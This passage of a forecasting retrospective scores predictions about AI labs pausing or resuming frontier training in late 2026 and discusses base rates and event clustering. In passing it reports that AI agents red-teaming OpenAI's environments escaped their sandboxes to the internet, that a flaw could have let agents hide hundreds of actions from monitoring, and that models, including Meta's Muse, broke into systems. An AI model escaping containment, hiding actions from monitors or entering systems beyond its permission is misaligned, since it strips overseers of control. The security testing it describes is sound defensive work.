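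Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press. Investors who had read the prospectus had no new reason to sell over the training delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

In October Amodei also wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If the question did not exclude past delays, a judge could have resolved it as Yes on that post alone.

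### What Google and OpenAI did

Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced, so the restricted phase lasted 13 days. Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026) reports that Google also halved the price until 30 November, which a company would be unlikely to do if it were about to withdraw the model.

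Two more models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, followed within weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026). The article also mentions a fourth, Gemini 4 Neon, but only a weaker source, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), gives its date as 18 November. Google appears to have announced no safety-related delay or pause in these two months, so the answer is No.

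The opening of Argon was one of the indicators. Suppose Google would open Argon by mid-October in 80% of cases where it later announces no delay, and in 30% of cases where it announces one. An opening by then lowers the probability of a delay from 0.22 to 0.066/0.690, or about 0.10. If Google announces no delay, the squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It first disclosed this on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so the disclosure lag was 22 days. Before restarting, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software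 and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it repaired these.

The signs chosen for OpenAI would have been of little use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how, on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A forecaster might have lowered the chance of a restart that day, although training had already been running for three weeks. The trigger point, Argon's general release, would have moved the forecast in the right direction, but it came 12 days after OpenAI's decision and so can't have hurried it.

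OpenAI also published a statement on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's essay (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety improved. The statement announced no new pause, so it doesn't affect the score. OpenAI also plans to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, which may help future forecasters (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the nearest thing to a model's IQ.

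### The score

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces a delay or pause | 0.71 | Yes | 0.08 |
| Google announces a delay or pause | 0.22 | No | 0.05 |
| OpenAI announces that it has resumed | 0.85 | Yes | 0.02 |

The Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

The Brier score depends on which events count as comparable. If a forecaster had excluded the restriction of Mythos 5, Anthropic's likelihood would have been 0.53. If the forecaster had also counted Argon's phased launch, Google's would have been 0.53 too. Both choices are defensible, and together they raise the score to 0.17.

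### If the question had been about the decision

A question about when each company *decided* is much harder to score. Amodei says only "recently", so it is unclear whether Anthropic chose to delay pretraining in October or in September, before the forecast. He doesn't date the hold on releases either. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, the day of the forecast. A judge who includes that day will score the restart as Yes, but one who counts only later events could say OpenAI had nothing left to resume.

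| Question | Forecast | Error on the kindest reading | Error on the harshest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic decides on a delay or pause | 0.71 | 0.08 (decided in October or November) | 0.50 (decided everything earlier) |
| Google decides on a delay or pause | 0.22 | 0.05 (made no such decision) | 0.61 (made one in secret) |
| OpenAI resumes | 0.90 | 0.01 (1 October counts) | 0.81 (1 October is too early) |

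The OpenAI forecast is 0.90 here because the company no longer has to announce anything. Under the most favorable interpretations, the Brier score is still 0.05. There is no sign of a secret hold at Google, but even without one the score could be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Nobody outside the companies can tell which score is right.

### Why clusters break the rule

The formula assumes that one announcement doesn't change the chance of another, but in 2026 announcements came in clusters. Four developers, including Meta, disclosed break-ins by their own models between 21 July and 18 September. Meta's Muse model entered another company's systems during a security test, according to KTVU. One disclosure led other developers to search their records, and some of those searches led to pauses.

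Suppose that Anthropic announces a delay or pause on average once every 300 days in calm periods and once every 30 days in troubled ones. If half of June to September was calm, we would expect about 2.2 announcements, close to the two it made. Over the 61 days of October and November, the chance of at least one is 0.87 if the trouble continues and 0.18 if calm returns. If those are equally likely, the chance is 0.53. Using only the average rate would give 0.67, which is too high because announcements cluster in troubled periods, and a second or third adds nothing to the chance of at least one.

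The small count is also a problem because many different underlying rates could produce two events. A standard correction averages over those rates and replaces the formula with 1 − (2/3)^(n + 0.5). This lowers Anthropic's likelihood from 0.71 to 0.64 and Google's from 0.22 to 0.18.

On 1 October a forecaster had good reason to expect the trouble to continue, because OpenAI had just stopped training and Google had just admitted its own break-ins. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have assigned a higher probability to a delay by Anthropic and earned a better score. But if Amodei is right that no incident prompted the delay, the forecaster would have predicted it correctly on the basis of events that contributed to it only indirectly, if at all.

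### Why three answers cannot validate the method

If the three likelihoods were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be 0.17, so the actual score of 0.05 was partly luck. The likelier answer came true on all three questions. The chance of that was 0.71 × 0.78 × 0.85, or 0.47, if the forecasts were right, and 0.125 if each question was a coin toss. The result is therefore only about four times as probable if the forecasts were right as if the questions were coin tosses. A forecaster who already knew the answers could also have produced a score this good or better.

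The method would need about 30 independent questions like these before its expected advantage over always answering 0.5 was twice the standard error of that advantage, a common test for ruling out luck. At three questions every two months, that would take 20 months, during which the companies would probably rewrite their policies more than once. These three questions were also not independent, because another serious incident in October could have delayed OpenAI's restart and pushed Anthropic and Google towards pauses of their own.
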